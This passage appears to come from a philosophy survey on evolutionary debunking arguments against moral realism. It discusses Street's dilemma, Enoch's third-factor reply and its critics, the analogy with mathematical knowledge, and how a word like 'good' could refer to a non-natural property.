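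A naturalist could answer that our attitudes determine which property goodness is. Street thinks this answer escapes her dilemma by giving up realism. She counts Railton's account of a person's good as antirealist because, on his account, what is good for people changes if what they would want when fully informed changes. She also counts as antirealist theories on which our actual attitudes permanently fix what "good" stands for. People with other attitudes could fix what their own word stands for in the same way, and neither group would be making a mistake.

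Naturalists are in a better position than non-naturalists because they can explain how people detect wrongness in particular cases, since cruelty and broken promises have observable effects. They have not explained how we know that those are the features that matter, but Cornell realists face the same gap when they say that goodness consists in satisfying human needs. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the stronger claim that moral attitudes track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed.

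### Enoch's appeal to the value of survival

Non-naturalists cannot say that our ancestors detected moral facts, so Enoch looks for a third factor that explains both the beliefs and the facts. He compares this to pre-established harmony, Leibniz's theory that mind and body keep in step because God arranged them to, without either affecting the other. Enoch's version needs no God:

1. Natural selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing whatever promoted survival or reproductive success.
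2. Survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good.
3. So what promotes survival is usually good to some extent.
4. So selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that are often true.
5. Reflection can start from these beliefs and correct or extend them.
6. So it is not a coincidence that many of our moral beliefs are true.

A parent might believe that it is good to feed a hungry child. Natural selection favoured this belief because feeding children helps them survive, which is also why feeding them is good. The same natural fact explains the belief and makes it true, although the goodness itself never affects the parent.

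Horn doubts that the second premise is strong enough. Survival could be somewhat good even if natural beauty were so much more valuable that we all ought to sacrifice our lives for it, or if excruciating suffering were better still. These views are absurd but consistent with Enoch's premise. He needs to assume much more about what is good and how much it matters to explain why our moral outlook as a whole is roughly correct. He could add premises about pain, friendship or fairness, but each would be another moral belief that he was assuming to be true.

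The more common objection is that he assumes what he has to show. Horn compares the realist to someone who discovers that a cult leader implanted all their beliefs about the supernatural, and that the leader got those beliefs from visions caused by a new drug. Checking the visions against the implanted beliefs would be pointless, since they would agree even if the drug produced nonsense. In the same way, selection would make survival seem good to us whether or not it was.

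Realists reply that we check perception by using perception. Biologists explain why eyesight is reliable, but they have to use their eyes to learn biology. Horn accepts that moral beliefs, like perceptual ones, start out with some justification, but he thinks they can lose it. If you learned that a demon of unknown intentions caused all your perceptions, you would have no proof that they were false. You still could not restore your confidence in them by noting that the demon had shown you a world that seemed to obey Newton's laws and that the real world obeys them too.

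This objection succeeds if Enoch has to convince a neutral judge that our moral beliefs are reliable, because he would be begging the question. But if he only has to show that non-naturalists who accept ordinary moral beliefs can explain why those beliefs are true, he may use moral premises, just as biologists may use observations. Bhogal, in *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?*, thinks Enoch may use them, because anyone explaining a match between beliefs and facts can start by supposing that there is one.

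Bhogal's own objection is that a common explanation does not always remove a coincidence. Suppose a boy throws two balls, which collide in the air and fly onto different balconies. Each hits a piano and strikes the high A. The collision explains both notes, but it is still a coincidence that they are the same. Cosmologists have reasoned this way about radiation left over from the early universe. Its temperature is almost exactly 2.725 kelvin everywhere, even in regions that, according to older versions of the Big Bang theory, were too far apart ever to have interacted. In those versions, the state of the universe just after the Big Bang explains the temperature in every region. Cosmologists still regarded the match as a coincidence and counted it as a strong reason to reject those versions.

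Enoch's third factor seems to leave a coincidence of this kind. Survival explains the parent's belief through natural selection and the goodness of feeding the child through a moral principle, but nothing connects the two explanations. If the true principle had been that only natural beauty matters, selection would have worked the same way. Enoch admits that some luck remains, since evolution happened to "aim" at something good. His account improves matters by replacing many lucky matches with a few, but the remaining luck still counts against his theory.

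Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues in response to Street that realists can accept one side of her dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. If he is right, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts that realists already faced about moral knowledge. This reply to the evolutionary argument may be correct, but it does not answer those older doubts.

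### Whether the challenge needs moral assumptions

Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, argues that Street and her allies cannot show that our moral beliefs are unreliable if they forbid all moral assumptions. Their argument could rely on either of two principles:

- If you have no good reason to think a belief is true, you cannot rationally keep it.
- If you have good reason to think a belief is mistaken, you cannot rationally keep it.

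A "good reason" here has to be independent of the beliefs in question, or realists could insist that survival is good. But the first principle would then require us to give up science as well, including the theory of evolution, because we have no reason to trust our senses that is independent of everything we have learned through them.

The second principle is more plausible, but it requires evidence that our moral beliefs are mistaken. To get this evidence from evolution, a critic has to show that the beliefs evolution favours differ from the true ones. Vavova thinks some do. For example, suspicion of people who look different may once have been adaptive, but racial discrimination is wrong. This example, however, relies on a moral belief. Without any moral beliefs, we could not say whether evolution had led us towards the truth or away from it. And if the critic allows us to assume that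 discrimination is wrong, we may also assume that pain is bad and survival is good, and conclude that evolution did fairly well.

Vavova's dilemma is effective against the claim that evolution has probably misled us, but less effective against the coincidence argument, which does not include that claim. Andy did not need independent information about spirit animals to see that his intuition about them was worthless. Horn's demon example illustrates the same point about perception. Vavova can fairly ask why such cases do not lead to scepticism about everything. The best answer is that we can explain why our perceptual beliefs match the facts, even though we have to use perception to find the explanation. The available explanations of why our moral beliefs match non-natural moral facts still seem to leave something to luck, even if we grant that those beliefs are true.

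### The comparison with mathematics

If numbers exist outside space and time, they cause nothing either. Hartry Field argued in the 1980s that people who believe in such numbers must explain why mathematicians' beliefs about them are so often true. Few people would give up arithmetic because they lacked that explanation, so non-naturalists can ask why anyone should give up moral facts for the same reason.

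One common reply is that only true beliefs about arithmetic would have helped our ancestors. If two lions walk behind a bush and one walks out, a person who thinks that none are left is likely to be killed. Justin Clarke-Doane answers in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) that the danger comes from the lion, which is behind the bush whether or not numbers exist. A belief that led people to run away would have been just as useful if there were no numbers. So evolution does not explain our knowledge of abstract numbers any better than it explains our knowledge of non-natural moral facts.

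Another defense of both mathematics and morality appeals to necessity. Seven could not have failed to be prime, and most realists think that torture for fun could not have failed to be wrong. If evolution also made it practically inevitable that we would believe these things, we could not easily have been mistaken about them. Clarke-Doane has argued that once we know this, it is unclear what further doubt should arise from lacking an explanation of why our beliefs match the facts. Pruss thinks that a match can still be a coincidence even when both sides of it are necessary. Suppose that someone tossed a coin a thousand times and that the results, written as ones and zeros, matched the first thousand binary digits of pi. We would want an explanation, and it would not help to learn that pi could not have had other digits and that the laws of physics had fixed every toss.

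Clarke-Doane thinks that mathematics and morality differ in another way. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one line through a point not on a given line is parallel to that line. In hyperbolic geometry, there are many. Mathematicians no longer ask which geometry is true as pure mathematics, because each describes its own kind of space. A mathematical pluralist extends this to all of mathematics and holds that every consistent theory truly describes some part of mathematical reality. Mathematicians can then hardly fail to have true beliefs as long as their theories are consistent, so pluralism explains their success without relying on coincidence.

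A moral pluralist could similarly hold that every consistent moral code truly describes its own property. Consequentialists would be right about one kind of "ought" and their opponents about another. But a doctor who ought to kill one patient to save five in one sense, and ought not to in the other, would still have to decide what to do. Clarke-Doane stresses in his comments on Williamson that scientists may choose between rival sets of basic concepts by asking which is more natural, whereas conclusions about what we should do are supposed to bear on what we actually do.

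The comparison with mathematics therefore helps non-naturalists less than they hoped. It shows that lacking causal effects is not a problem unique to moral facts. But non-naturalists cannot adopt pluralism, the most promising explanation of mathematical knowledge, because they want a single set of moral truths with authority over everyone. They can reject pluralism in mathematics too, but then they need another explanation for both mathematical and moral knowledge.

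### How a word could refer to a non-natural property

To have true beliefs about non-natural goodness, people must first be able to think and talk about it. Suikkanen (2017), in *Non-Naturalism and Reference*, asks what connects the word "good" to that property. Boyd could say that goodness regulates how people use the word, but a property without effects can't do that. Saying that "good" refers to whatever fits a certain description doesn't solve the problem either. A description in only non-moral words seems to pick out a natural property, while one that uses moral words leaves us to explain how those words got their reference.

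Non-naturalists must explain why the word "good" refers to goodness rather than to any of three kinds of rival property. One is the long disjunctive natural property that Jackson described, which necessarily belongs to all and only the good things. Another is a different non-natural property, such as rightness. The third is an artificial mixture, such as being good if in our part of the universe and cruel if elsewhere.

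Ralph Wedgwood looks for the connection in the way people reason. Anyone who understands "or" is prepared to infer "It is raining or snowing" from "It is raining" or from "It is snowing". Wedgwood thinks "or" stands for whatever makes sense of these rules of inference. Its meaning must ensure that the rules never lead from truth to falsehood and that they cover every case in which the conclusion is true. The only meaning that does both makes an "or" sentence true exactly when at least one of its parts is true.

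Wedgwood treats "better than" in the same way. The rule is that anyone who accepts that X is better than Y is rationally committed to preferring X to Y. A preference cannot be true or false, so he calls a preference correct when it fits the goals of practical reasoning, whatever those are. "Better than" must then refer to the relation that holds between X and Y exactly when it is correct to prefer X to Y. Enoch adopted this account with minor changes because it explains what moral words refer to by their role in deciding what to do, and does not require moral facts to cause anything.

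Suikkanen objects that the account cannot distinguish non-natural betterness from the natural property that always accompanies it. If the two hold in the same possible cases, then preferring what has the natural property is also always correct, so the rule fits both. Wedgwood may not mind this, since he allows that his theory would be compatible with reductive naturalism if the goals of practical reasoning had a natural description. But a non-naturalist who uses the theory needs the rule to fit only non-natural betterness.

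Suikkanen's own proposal, like Dunaway and McPherson's reply to Moral Twin Earth, relies on reference magnets, which he takes to be properties that make the things that have them fundamentally alike. He argues that naturalists need them too. When kindness leads someone to say "good", the causal chain also includes light, signals in the eye and events in the brain, which differ from case to case. We can invent any number of patchwork properties by picking one link from each chain, and these are just as well connected to the word as kindness is. Causes alone do not rule out the patchworks, but a preference for more unified properties does. That preference is not causal, so Suikkanen thinks "good" could refer to non-natural goodness, since good things are more fundamentally alike in being good than in having the long disjunctive property.

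This puts the two views on a more equal footing, but only if there is a non-natural property that makes good things alike, which naturalists deny. It is also hard to see how the proposal could distinguish goodness from rightness, since a non-naturalist may regard both as fundamental. Suikkanen considers this the most difficult of the three challenges. Non-naturalists could combine his proposal with Wedgwood's, using a word's role to narrow down the candidate properties and the unity of a property to choose between those that remain.

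Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) shows why realists need a word's role to determine what it refers to. He considers communities, like the one on Moral Twin Earth, that use a word to guide decisions just as we use "ought", but whose word stands for a different property. If a realist says that people ought to live by our word, that claim uses our "ought", and the other communities can make the same claim using theirs. Realists can rule out such communities if any two words with the same role in deciding what to do must refer to the same property. They would then have to explain why only one property is suited to that role.
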